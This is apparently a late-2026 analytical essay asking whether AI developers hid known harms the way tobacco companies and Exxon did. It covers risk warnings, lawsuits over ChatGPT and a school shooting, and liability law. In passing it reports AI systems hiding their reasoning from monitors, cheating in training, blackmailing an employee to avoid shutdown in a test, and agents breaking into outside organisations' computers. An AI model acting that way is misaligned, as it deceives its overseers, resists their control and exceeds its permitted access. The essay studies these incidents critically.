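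Amodei's September essay comes closer to Hubinger's view. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because developers were using AI to build the next generation of AI. He thought this process, called *recursive self-improvement*, could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control the systems if left unchecked. He also believed that if slowing down gave developers "even an extra year or two" to work on alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. This implies he thought the risk on the existing schedule was much higher than it needed to be.

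OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave a similar warning that month. According to KEYT, a Californian television station, he believes AI capabilities are advancing faster than researchers' ability to reliably monitor and control them. He also wrote that he was concerned that "no one is prepared" for machine intelligence to keep rising rapidly. In the same week, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, promised that the company would slow or stop any system that it could not properly safeguard. To keep that promise, OpenAI must be able to tell which systems it has failed to safeguard, but Pachocki had warned that researchers' ability to monitor AI reliably was falling behind its capabilities.

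Two months later, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) explained why some staff expect existing methods to stop working. Developers train their best models partly by reinforcement learning, in which they give the model tasks, score the results, and strengthen whatever behaviour earned a high score. If a model cheats to get a high score and nobody notices, the training strengthens the cheating. More capable models are better at finding ways to cheat, including ways round safety restrictions.

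Developers have tried to catch models cheating by reading the reasoning that the models write out before they answer or act. This works only if the written reasoning matches what actually leads to the action. Mills' sources said that the most advanced internal models had shown patterns of hiding their reasoning entirely or writing a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. If so, cheating becomes harder to detect as models get better at it. One researcher told her that models smarter than their developers would "be able to trick us successfully", and that many of the methods used until then would no longer help.

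Some safeguards work on current models. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* describes a test in which Anthropic gave Claude control of an email account at an invented company. The emails revealed that the company was about to shut Claude down, and that the only employee who could prevent this was having an affair. Claude threatened to expose him. After Anthropic made changes and repeated the test, Claude no longer attempted blackmail. This is good evidence that developers can correct a failure once they have found it, but weaker evidence about later models, which might pass only because they recognise the test.

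Nearly all insiders who have spoken agree that existing methods would not be enough for superintelligence, but they disagree about how soon it will arrive and whether better methods will come first. According to Mills, some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI believe the control problem is fixable, while others are not convinced and want companies to stop training new models altogether. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that "the hardest safety work is still ahead".

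### What Anthropic told investors

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic publicly filed its prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public. Of its 335 pages, 93 were about risks. Anthropic wrote that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. It added that models might "resist shutdown", that a flaw in one model might pass undetected into the models it helps to build, and that new models might develop too quickly for the company to evaluate and safeguard them. It also doubted that the whole insurance industry could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

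A prospectus is strong evidence that a company knows about a risk, but poor evidence of how likely the company thinks it is. Companies list every danger their lawyers can think of, because investors may sue over one they left out. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists are common. Roger Cohen's warning of possible catastrophe may never have reached Exxon's senior management. Anthropic as a company has said publicly that it considers an existential catastrophe possible, so its directors can't later say that the warning never reached them.

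The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found Anthropic's S-1 filing much milder than what the company says elsewhere. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, he complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly, treats alignment problems mostly as ordinary ones, and plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also considers recursive self-improvement the core of the business plan, because Anthropic claims in the filing that it will lose to its rivals without it. In a September essay, Amodei had written that companies must pursue recursive self-improvement "very carefully, if at all". Both statements are public, so neither was hidden, but someone who read only the prospectus would be less worried than someone who read only the essay.

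### Is the alarm greater in private?

Coxon said it was. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible", and that he had heard the same people express fear privately. When he resigned, his colleagues discussed it in a company chat that the New York Times later saw. One wrote, "It's what we've all been saying. It's just public-facing now." Another wrote that "Jacob took the group chat public". Connor Leahy, who works for a group that lobbies for AI regulation, told the newspaper that people had long kept quiet for fear of seeming alarmist.

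The messages show that Coxon wasn't an eccentric within the company, but they don't show how many colleagues agreed with him or how likely they thought extinction was. Employees who share a leaked warning with a reporter are also likely to be among the more worried. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people, some outside the two companies, and Anthropic alone had about 5,300 employees at the end of September. The open letter that nearly 1,400 employees of AI companies signed in July is a better measure of how widespread the concern is. But the signatories were asking the American government to regulate AI and slow its development, and a person might sign such a letter without fearing extinction.

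The testimony also conflicts on who is most worried. Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", but several of Mills' sources considered executives "out of touch with the severity of safety risks". Marks may have been thinking of senior researchers, who see more of the evidence than junior staff do, rather than executives. An employee who thinks the company should stop could also mistake an executive's decision to keep building for a lack of concern. The executive might think the chance of catastrophe is 20% but expect rivals to build the technology if the company stopped.

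The private messages add little to what developers had already said publicly. Altman told his staff in a meeting that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. He also said publicly that he agreed with Amodei about pacing AI development and that it had been "a primary topic" of recent discussions at OpenAI, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. The gap between private and public statements is therefore much narrower than at the cigarette companies, which publicly said there was no proof of harm while a chemist at Reynolds called the evidence overwhelming.

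The gap is wider for particular models. Mills' sources said that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their newest internal models, which had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in tests. That claim about existing systems goes well beyond a general warning about the future. The companies' replies to her were milder. OpenAI said that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it had delayed training a recent model to allow for more security work.

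### Do outside scientists agree with them?

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and her colleagues surveyed 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that most were academics with no company affiliation. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was therefore at least 10%, close to what Amodei and Hubinger have said. But the survey question was broader than Hubinger's claim because it included disempowerment and wasn't limited to the next ten years.

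Surveys like this are limited because researchers who worry about AI may be more willing to answer, and because writing good machine learning papers doesn't make someone good at forecasting humanity's future. But the survey makes it hard to argue that developers hold much more alarming views than their colleagues in universities.

Individual experts differ enormously, as the table shows. The first three rows are people at AI companies.

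| Person | What might happen | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI | AI destroys humanity | 20% |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Catastrophe for civilisation | 10–25% |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | AI kills everyone within ten years | Over 10% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 | AI destroys humanity | 10–50% |
| Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 | "Doom" soon after AI reaches human level | 50% |
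| Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 | AI kills everyone | About 80% |
| Yann LeCun, who runs his own AI company | Not worried | None given |

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who is also alarmed. LeCun has long argued that the language models on which Anthropic and OpenAI rely cannot reach human-level intelligence. If he is right, those companies are not close to building the systems they fear. Both he and the developers who disagree with him have money at stake, and his own company is worth about $3 billion.

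*White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) gave a related reason for calm: models keep failing at simple tasks, so they will need human supervision for the foreseeable future. That argument, made in October 2025, is now weaker. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician has since used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics. A system that can do that may still need supervision, but it is less safe to assume that its supervisors will understand what it is doing.

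Jensen Huang heads Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies use, and he would lose a great deal if governments limited the training of new models. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* reports that he has called fears of an AI catastrophe nothing but a distraction, but also said that "we have to shut the labs down" if the models prove unsafe.

Exxon's managers could look up a range for climate sensitivity that most scientists accepted. AI researchers have no such range for the chance that AI causes human extinction. They can't calculate it from well-tested physics, and their estimates range from close to zero to about 80%. An AI developer who says 1% or 10% is therefore within the range of outside opinion and can't be accused of ignoring a consensus.

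AI developers know more than outsiders do about whether their safeguards are adequate, because they can test models that nobody else has seen. A university researcher can read a company's published results but can't check whether an unreleased model hides its reasoning. Amodei has proposed that independent evaluators work inside the companies with the same access as employees, and Anthropic has begun to let them in. Until such evaluators can report freely, outside scientists will be much less able to check developers' claims about their safeguards than they were to check Exxon's claims.

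### The charge that the warnings are strategic

Some critics think that the developers exaggerate the danger on purpose. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, published by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, compares them with the tobacco industry, which responded to evidence of harm by asking for more research. He argues that AI companies draw attention to hypothetical future disasters, which makes present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes look small and suggests that only the companies can control what they have built.

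Kayser-Bril's main evidence is the timing. In March 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, Musk and other executives called for a pause in training new models, and none of them paused. In May the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a public statement about the risk of extinction. By September the president of the European Commission was repeating the statement's words and praising voluntary rules, and a few months later she pushed to weaken the Act. He thinks it more likely that the executives saw how well the story worked than that they planned this together.

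In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, of pursuing a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He meant that Clark was trying to scare governments into adopting rules that protect large companies from smaller competitors. Others think AI developers' warnings of catastrophe are advertising, because a product powerful enough to cause one would also seem powerful enough to do useful work for customers.

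Alexander replies that all these stories are false. He points out that experts with no company to promote are just as worried, and that several people gave up large sums to leave and speak out. Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI. The leaders were also saying the same things before they had companies. Amodei was debating the risk from superintelligence in 2013, when he did not work in technology. In February 2015, ten months before he started OpenAI, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

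This is strong evidence that the leaders didn't invent their fears to sell a product or avoid a law. It doesn't fully answer Kayser-Bril, because people can choose to voice a sincere belief when doing so helps them. An executive who has feared extinction since 2013 may also be glad when politicians worry about that instead of deepfakes. Tom's Hardware reports that the AI safety bill Anthropic has proposed applies only where 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage are at stake. Such a bill would do little about the everyday harms that concern Kayser-Bril.

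Anthropic's prospectus counts against the theory that talk of extinction is advertising. If such talk raised the company's value, Anthropic should have featured it most prominently in the document written for prospective shareholders. Mowshowitz found instead that the company wanted to sound as normal as possible. It seems to have thought the subject would put investors off.

The companies' decision to keep building is also ambiguous evidence of what they believe. Critics reasonably ask why anyone who thought a product had a 10 or 20% chance of causing a catastrophe would make it. Amodei answers that others, including authoritarian governments, would build it anyway, and that Anthropic can make the outcome safer by taking part and setting an example. Someone who believed this would behave much like someone who did not believe in the danger at all, so we can't tell from developers' behaviour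 whether they believe in it. Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety whom Albergotti quotes, accepts that Anthropic's staff are sincerely worried and calls the company hypocritical for that reason.

The beliefs that suit the companies need the most checking. Joseph Cullman of Philip Morris had a strong incentive to believe that cigarettes would be exonerated. Amodei has little to gain from thinking that AI might kill everyone, but a great deal to gain from thinking that AI can be built safely and that the world is better off if Anthropic is one of the companies building it. He may be right about both. His long record of worrying about AI is good evidence that he means his warnings, but not that either of those beliefs is true.

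## Have AI companies held back specific knowledge of harm?

AI developers' warnings about catastrophe are mostly forecasts about future systems. A company can be frank about those and still keep quiet about harm its existing products have done. AI companies could more easily repeat what the cigarette makers did with this existing harm, because their staff may hold records of it that outsiders can't read. In 2026, lawsuits and a series of hacks by AI agents revealed some of these records. Most concern OpenAI, whose ChatGPT is the subject of most of the lawsuits over chatbots, according to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026).

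### The account OpenAI closed before a school shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. Six of the victims were at the local secondary school. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier without telling the police. The public learned this later in February, when the Wall Street Journal reported it and OpenAI confirmed it (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026).

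OpenAI's vice president for global policy, O'Leary (2026), gave the company's version of events in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. In June 2025 an automated system detected the killer's account, and staff reviewed it to decide whether to ban it and whether to tell the police. They found no "credible and imminent planning", the company's threshold for calling the police. After the police released her name, OpenAI discovered that she had opened a second account.

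The letter doesn't say whether the staff agreed with each other. About a dozen employees discussed the posts, and some urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, according to the Wall Street Journal's report as relayed by The Decoder. The victims' lawsuits make stronger claims, and the evidence for them varies:

| Claim | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI detected the account in June 2025, and staff considered telling the police | Admitted |
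| Some staff saw a real threat and wanted to call the police | Reported by the press and alleged in the lawsuits |
| The team responsible for policy and public relations overruled them | Alleged; OpenAI denies it |
| OpenAI had a legal duty to warn someone | Disputed, and not yet decided |

The claim about the public relations team first appeared in thirty complaints filed on 2 September. One alleges "on information and belief" that Chris Lehane, who leads that team, or someone under him made the decision, and that Sam Altman approved it. Lawyers use that phrase when their client believes something but can't vouch for it first-hand. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond that Lehane had nothing to do with the decision and that the investigators report to Kwon himself. British Columbia's government, which sued later that month, also says leaders rejected a recommendation to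 notify the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*.

Even the staff who wanted to call the police could hardly have been sure that she would attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI reviews 10,000 violent accounts a year and ten of the users go on to attack someone. If reviewers want to report nine of those ten and about 1% of the others (roughly 100 people), a user they want to report has a 9 in 109 chance of being an attacker, or about 8%. That is much too low to say that the reviewers knew an attack was coming, but it might be high enough to justify calling the police. OpenAI's threshold required something closer to knowledge, though ignoring an 8% risk can still be reckless.

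The calls would also lead the police to investigate 100 people who were never going to hurt anyone. Partly for this reason, some critics of OpenAI don't want it to report more users. The law professor Geist (2026) argues in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* for making companies more open about their rules instead.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible and would refer the same account today. She said work on the new criteria had begun "several months ago", which suggests it started before the shooting. OpenAI didn't answer when Global News asked when the changes took effect. If they took effect before February, the company could have applied them to accounts it had already closed. Canada's AI minister later asked it to recheck a year of flagged messages, and The Logic reported that Altman told him this was already under way. Failing to recheck old files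 sooner may have been negligent, but it isn't evidence that anyone hid them.

British Columbia's officials accuse OpenAI more directly of concealment. Particle.news' *OpenAI Flagged Tumbler Ridge Suspect in 2025* reports their claim that OpenAI met them on 11 February, the day after the shooting, and didn't mention the account. The next day, OpenAI asked them to put it in touch with the police. This is weak evidence that OpenAI tried to hide the record, because the delay was short and the accusation comes from a province that is now suing the company.

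Altman apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police (Fortune (2026)). On 18 November, OpenAI asked a federal judge in California to dismiss all 41 lawsuits, arguing that it had no duty to alert the police. It said it is not a psychotherapist, who must warn the authorities about a patient's credible threats (Field (2026), in *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*). It also said none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026).

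That is a good answer to the claim that OpenAI could have known which school she would attack, but a weaker one to the claim that its staff had reason to think she might attack somewhere. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret* cites a Mother Jones report that OpenAI banned the account because she had discussed attacking a famous real shopping mall.

The public could not check either side's description, because OpenAI had asked the court to keep the full chat history secret. It argued that disclosure might harm the Canadian police investigation. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected this and two other arguments on 3 December, noting that no Canadian authority had formally asked for secrecy. She ordered the parties to file the complaints publicly on 8 December with only weapons instructions and one name removed, according to Infobae's *Una jueza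 de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026). Her order did not settle what OpenAI knew, and the parties still had to agree on what to black out in the full chat history, which runs to more than 4,000 pages.

### Florida's suit and the earlier deaths

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first US state to sue OpenAI. Its attorney general alleges that the company knowingly released ChatGPT while "suppressing internal safety warnings" (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026). The complaint links ChatGPT to suicides and to an April 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed two people. The gunman allegedly used ChatGPT to plan the attack.

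The most specific allegation about OpenAI's internal decisions concerns GPT-4o, a model it released in May 2024. According to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*, Florida alleges that OpenAI evaluated the model for only a week and that Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time. The state also says OpenAI's catastrophic-risk team later admitted that the testing was "squeezed". If true, these claims support a charge of recklessness better than one of knowledge, because a company that cuts its tests short learns less about its product. To prove knowledge, Florida would need a document in which someone reported a particular danger before the release.

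Facing similar claims in separate lawsuits over the university shooting, OpenAI says that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In late November it asked a federal court to dismiss the amended versions of those suits too (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). Unlike in the Tumbler Ridge case, the company has not admitted that its staff read the gunman's conversations before he attacked.

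The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI four months after his death. They say that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts instead of directing him toward help. They allege that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that the conversations continued. OpenAI denies causing his death, and replied in November 2025 that ChatGPT had told him more than 100 times to seek help.

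If the numbers in the complaint are right, a computer at OpenAI held strong evidence that Adam Raine was in danger. Perhaps no employee ever saw it, and it would be odd to say that anyone at the company knew about him. But OpenAI chose what its software would do after flagging a message, and its managers could foresee that some of the flagged users would be suicidal teenagers. Their knowledge of that group therefore matters more than whether they knew about him.

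Another chatbot company, Character.AI, settled five cases about teenagers' suicides and mental health crises in January 2026, according to The Next Web's *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*. A settlement doesn't establish what a company knew, and it ends the lawsuit that could force the company to hand over internal documents.

Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October, alleging that it had knowingly misled the public about ChatGPT's safety (Field, 2026, *Eight States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT Safety Risks*). The company replied that it had built industry-leading protections for young users and that "no system can be perfect" (Newsroom America, 2026, *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*). By early December, no court had ruled on whether OpenAI had hidden a known danger from ChatGPT's users. A federal judge had sent Florida's case back to state court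 in September, but that ruling decided only which court would hear the case (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

### What Meta's research cost it

The states suing OpenAI are using an approach that worked against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. In March 2026, juries found against Meta in two cases about harm to young users, awarding $375 million in New Mexico and $6 million in California, where Google also lost. The Next Web compares such cases to the tobacco litigation, which it says succeeded because the industry knew the risks, suppressed the evidence and sold cigarettes as safe.

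Internal research can provide the first part of that argument. Court filings in a related federal case, which became public in November 2025, describe a 2020 Meta study called Project Mercury. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The filings allege that Meta then ended the project without publishing the results, and that an employee compared this to the tobacco industry's silence about cigarettes. Meta replied that it had stopped because the study's method was flawed. The method may have been flawed, since participants knew they had given up Facebook and may have expected to feel better. But even a flawed study would make it hard for Meta to tell a jury that the possibility of harm had not occurred to it by then.

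Many people worry that verdicts like these will lead companies to do less research on their own products, because a company that had never run the study would have had no results to hand over. Lawyers at the cigarette companies reasoned the same way decades ago, steering scientists away from some questions and warning staff about what they wrote down.

OpenAI voluntarily published one such finding in October 2025, when it estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 1.2 million of about 800 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The estimate doesn't measure whether ChatGPT harmed these people, but lawyers can use it to show that the company knows how many vulnerable people rely on its product. If OpenAI loses cases because of the estimate, while a competitor that never made one does not, other companies will be reluctant to collect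 similar data.

Courts could reduce this problem by applying the doctrine of wilful blindness to companies that avoid such research, but that works only if a plaintiff can show that the company suspected what the research would find. Governments could instead require every large developer to run certain studies and publish the results, so that no company would gain by avoiding the research.

### How quickly did they disclose the hacks?

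AI agents broke into outside organisations' computers several times in 2026. These incidents are a clearer test of disclosure than the chatbot deaths because fewer people dispute what happened. The dates for Hugging Face come from OpenAI's August 2026 incident report and coverage of it, and those for Anthropic come from a July 2026 report by the Anadolu Agency.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When outsiders heard |
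|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude models breached three organisations | From April | By 30 July | Anthropic announced it on 30 July |
| An OpenAI agent got into an Australian portal for Medicare, the public health insurer | June | August | OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September |
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July |

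A company's delay in noticing an incident is different from its delay in disclosing it. OpenAI took about two months to find out what its agent had done in Australia. That is evidence of poor monitoring, but OpenAI couldn't have disclosed what it hadn't yet noticed. It then waited between 10 and 40 days to tell anyone, depending on when in August it found out. It may have spent some of that time confirming the facts. But the Australian government needed to know quickly in case personal records were exposed, and OpenAI could have said that its investigation was unfinished.

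The Hugging Face attack was an easier test of OpenAI's candour, because Hugging Face had already announced that someone had attacked it, and OpenAI would have taken a large risk by hiding its part. But OpenAI did more than it had to by letting two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records. The two groups published their findings on 26 August.

Anthropic disclosed its three breaches itself, which counts in its favour. They happened during cybersecurity tests that the company had set up wrongly, and the earliest took up to four months to become public. By comparison, British American Tobacco's nicotine research stayed out of public view for about three decades.

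More incidents may become public. By October OpenAI was reviewing its agents' activity over recent months and notifying the organisations they had affected, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* reports that OpenAI and other AI companies are investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, though many may be trivial. An organisation that hasn't been notified can't tell whether the agents didn't affect it or OpenAI hasn't reached its case yet.

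On 28 September, Florida cited the incidents involving Hugging Face and the Australian portal in its lawsuit when it asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside supervision, according to La Nación's *La nueva batalla judicial de Florida con la IA*.

### What outsiders still can't see

METR and Redwood could examine the Hugging Face records only because OpenAI allowed them to. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, two of whom had investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information. According to KJZZ, Balesni wrote that he was told the company no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any of its intellectual property. Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the three shared.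 Even if OpenAI had good grounds, the firings could discourage other employees from talking to evaluators.

Other employees complained for years about weak security, some of them before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, five people familiar with the matter said staff had told top leaders and the board that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain information about OpenAI's technology fairly easily. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security. Some details of these warnings became public only in November 2026, a month after the Justice Department announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer charged with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room.

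Governments have had mixed success in getting records. Canada's AI safety institute has gained access to all of OpenAI's "protocols", according to the minister quoted in iNFOnews' *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols*. These rules for handling dangerous conversations don't show how staff applied them to a particular user. In September, British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents about its dealings with Van Rootselaar, but OpenAI asked a court to review the order (The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026)).

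Unreleased models are the hardest for outsiders to check. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, helps a little by requiring the largest developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The state does not receive the models or the test results.

Under the same law, developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets the normal deadline at 72 hours. But California defines these incidents narrowly. A model that escapes its developer's control generally counts only if someone is hurt or killed, or if the model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe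 materially more likely. An agent that quietly enters a health insurer's website might not qualify. The reports are also exempt from the state's public records law, so the public may not see them.

California also protects some whistleblowers. Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents may report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues, and their employer may not punish them for it. The law doesn't list outside research groups such as METR among the protected recipients. An employee who takes a worrying test result to METR therefore has less protection than one who takes it to the attorney general, even though METR's researchers may understand the result better.

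None of these rules would have required OpenAI to call the police about the account it closed in June 2025. They cover catastrophes and models that escape control, whereas the danger in Tumbler Ridge came from one user. CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic, argues that Canada has the same gap, because restricting who may use chatbots doesn't establish what companies should do when their systems detect alarming behaviour.

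## Does the contrast between knowing and being uncertain hold for AI?

Written out in steps, the usual reply to people who compare AI developers with the tobacco companies and Exxon goes like this:

1. The tobacco companies and Exxon knew that their products did harm.
2. AI developers don't know whether theirs will.
3. Culpable deception requires knowledge.
4. So AI developers are not guilty of what the earlier companies did, and the comparison fails.

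Few writers state the whole contrast between companies that knew of the harm and AI developers who are uncertain. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), a paper on why people dismiss the dangers of AI, states the part about knowledge when it says that oil companies rejected public concern about the climate "despite knowing better". In the Capitol Forum's *It's Time to Hold AI Companies Liable*, a former AI regulator calls executives' knowledge the "linchpin" of the crackdown on Big Tobacco and asks what AI executives knew, and when. The essay *AI And The Merchants of Doubt* comes closest to the full contrast. It says that the tobacco companies sold doubt "after enough was already known", whereas people are arguing about AI while companies are still building it.

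The earlier companies deceived people, but they also did wrong by continuing to sell something dangerous, which a company can do without deceiving anyone. The conclusion therefore would not follow even if the first three steps were true.

### Which claims are we comparing?

The usual contrast is unfair because it compares the claim Exxon was most certain of in 1982, that the world would warm, with the claim AI developers are least certain of, that humanity will die out. It would also be unfair to reach the opposite conclusion by comparing Exxon's doubts about catastrophe with OpenAI's certainty that its agents attacked Hugging Face.

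The table therefore has the same questions for all three. The AI column is about catastrophe. The percentages for cigarettes and Exxon are judgements based on the wording of documents, while those for AI are figures that a few individuals have given.

| | Cigarettes in 1963 | Exxon in 1982 | AI developers in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the harm exists or will come | From somewhat over 50% to over 90% that smoking causes lung cancer, depending on the person | 90% or more that carbon dioxide will warm the earth, but much less that this will be catastrophic | Mostly 10 to 25%, among the few who give a number |
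| Size | About one heavy smoker in ten gets lung cancer | 1.5 to 4.5°C for a doubling of carbon dioxide, with very uncertain damage | Anything from damage to civilisation to human extinction |
| Timing | Already happening | Detectable around 2000, serious late in the 21st century | Within ten years, perhaps within a few |
| Prospect of a fix | Perhaps a safer cigarette in seven to ten years | New energy sources, which need about 50 years to win half the market | No plan yet for superintelligence, though more time would help |
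| Outside science | The main British and American health authorities call smoking a cause, and some scientists dissent | Broad agreement on warming, with a few dissenters | No agreement, with estimates from near zero to about 80% |
| What they told the public | There is no proof | Exxon was starting to publish its research, and its public appeals to doubt came later | Leaders warn of catastrophe, but companies are milder about particular models |

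AI developers are less sure that the harm will come than the tobacco companies and Exxon were, but the harm they fear is far larger, and they expect it sooner than Exxon expected serious warming. Exxon's most misleading public statements came about fifteen years after the memos behind the slogan "Exxon knew".

### Does blame require knowledge?

Criminal law usually requires a guilty state of mind, but knowledge is only one kind. Just Security, a legal analysis website, lists recklessness alongside intent and knowledge.

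Courts also treat wilful blindness as knowledge. Simons (2022), in *The Willful Blindness Doctrine*, gives the example of a courier who knows that two people deal in drugs and is paid by one to take a sealed box to the other. American federal courts can convict the courier of knowingly possessing drugs even though he never looked inside. Organisations have more ways than a courier to avoid finding out, because they can divide information among employees so that no one has all of it. Simon, in *Wrongs of Ignorance and Ambiguity*, calls deliberate ignorance a recurring theme of scandals from Watergate to Enron, and says that lawyers especially try to limit their responsibility this way.

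In civil law, negligence is often enough for liability, and Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, defends it as the main basis for suing AI developers. He suggests that if a model malfunctions badly enough, courts should let a jury infer carelessness from the malfunction alone, since the developer either skipped a precaution that would have revealed the danger or released the model knowing about it. The developer would be liable in both cases, but the court may add punitive damages if the victim can prove that it knew.

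Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, proposes a similar rule for criminal law. If an AI system caused serious harm, its developer would be guilty unless it could prove that it had taken reasonable precautions. Slabe models the rule on the British offence of failing to prevent fraud, which already works this way for large organisations. Honest uncertainty would not be a defence by itself, because the court would be judging the developer's precautions.

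Even so, liability can discourage companies from researching their own products, which Ramakrishnan finds "perverse" because society depends on AI developers to discover new dangers. He therefore wants regulators or neutral experts to check the developers' work before any harm occurs.

All these rules are about causing harm, whereas the argument's third step is about deception. Deception does require knowledge, but only of one's own beliefs. If a chief executive thinks a danger is fairly likely and denies it, she knows that she isn't saying what she thinks.

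### Death counts, physics and speculation

Someone could accept all of this and still argue that the contrast holds, because the tobacco companies and Exxon had better evidence than AI developers have. By 1963 epidemiologists had counted deaths among tens of thousands of smokers and non-smokers. Exxon's scientists had no measured warming in 1982, but scientists could measure in a laboratory how carbon dioxide absorbs heat, and different models roughly agreed on what would follow. The claim that AI could cause human extinction is not supported by a count of deaths or a tested theory.

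The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor conclude that estimating the probability of this kind of risk is "not meaningful", because there are no past data to check the estimates against. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes them as an example of a view it opposes. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, an AI developer's 10% is a different kind of number from a tobacco chemist's 90%, because no study could test it the way the next study of smokers' deaths could test the chemist's.

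American law is cautious for a similar reason. *The AI x-risk lawsuit waiting to happen*, a blog post whose author is not a lawyer, considers charging developers with reckless endangerment, the crime of needlessly putting lives at risk. Such a charge would be difficult because laws mostly exist to stop people from repeating acts that have already killed someone. A prosecutor can easily argue that fleeing the police in a van is as dangerous as fleeing in a car, but would have much more trouble finding a precedent for building a machine that might take over the world.

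This is a good reason to doubt anyone who claims to know that AI will cause a catastrophe, but it is a weaker reason to feel safe. We would have no record of human extinction whether the risk was large or small. Casper and colleagues point out that the space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine times before it exploded in 1986. If each flight had carried a 5% chance of disaster, the chance of nine safe flights would still have been 0.95⁹, or 63%.

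There is also some evidence from existing models, some of which have cheated in training, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while trying to beat a test. These incidents are a little like the tumours on the mice in 1953, since they show that something can go wrong in a simpler case but not that it will in the case that matters. Researchers could follow up the mouse experiment by studying smokers, but they can't study human extinction in time to warn people about it.

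### How certain must a reckless person be?

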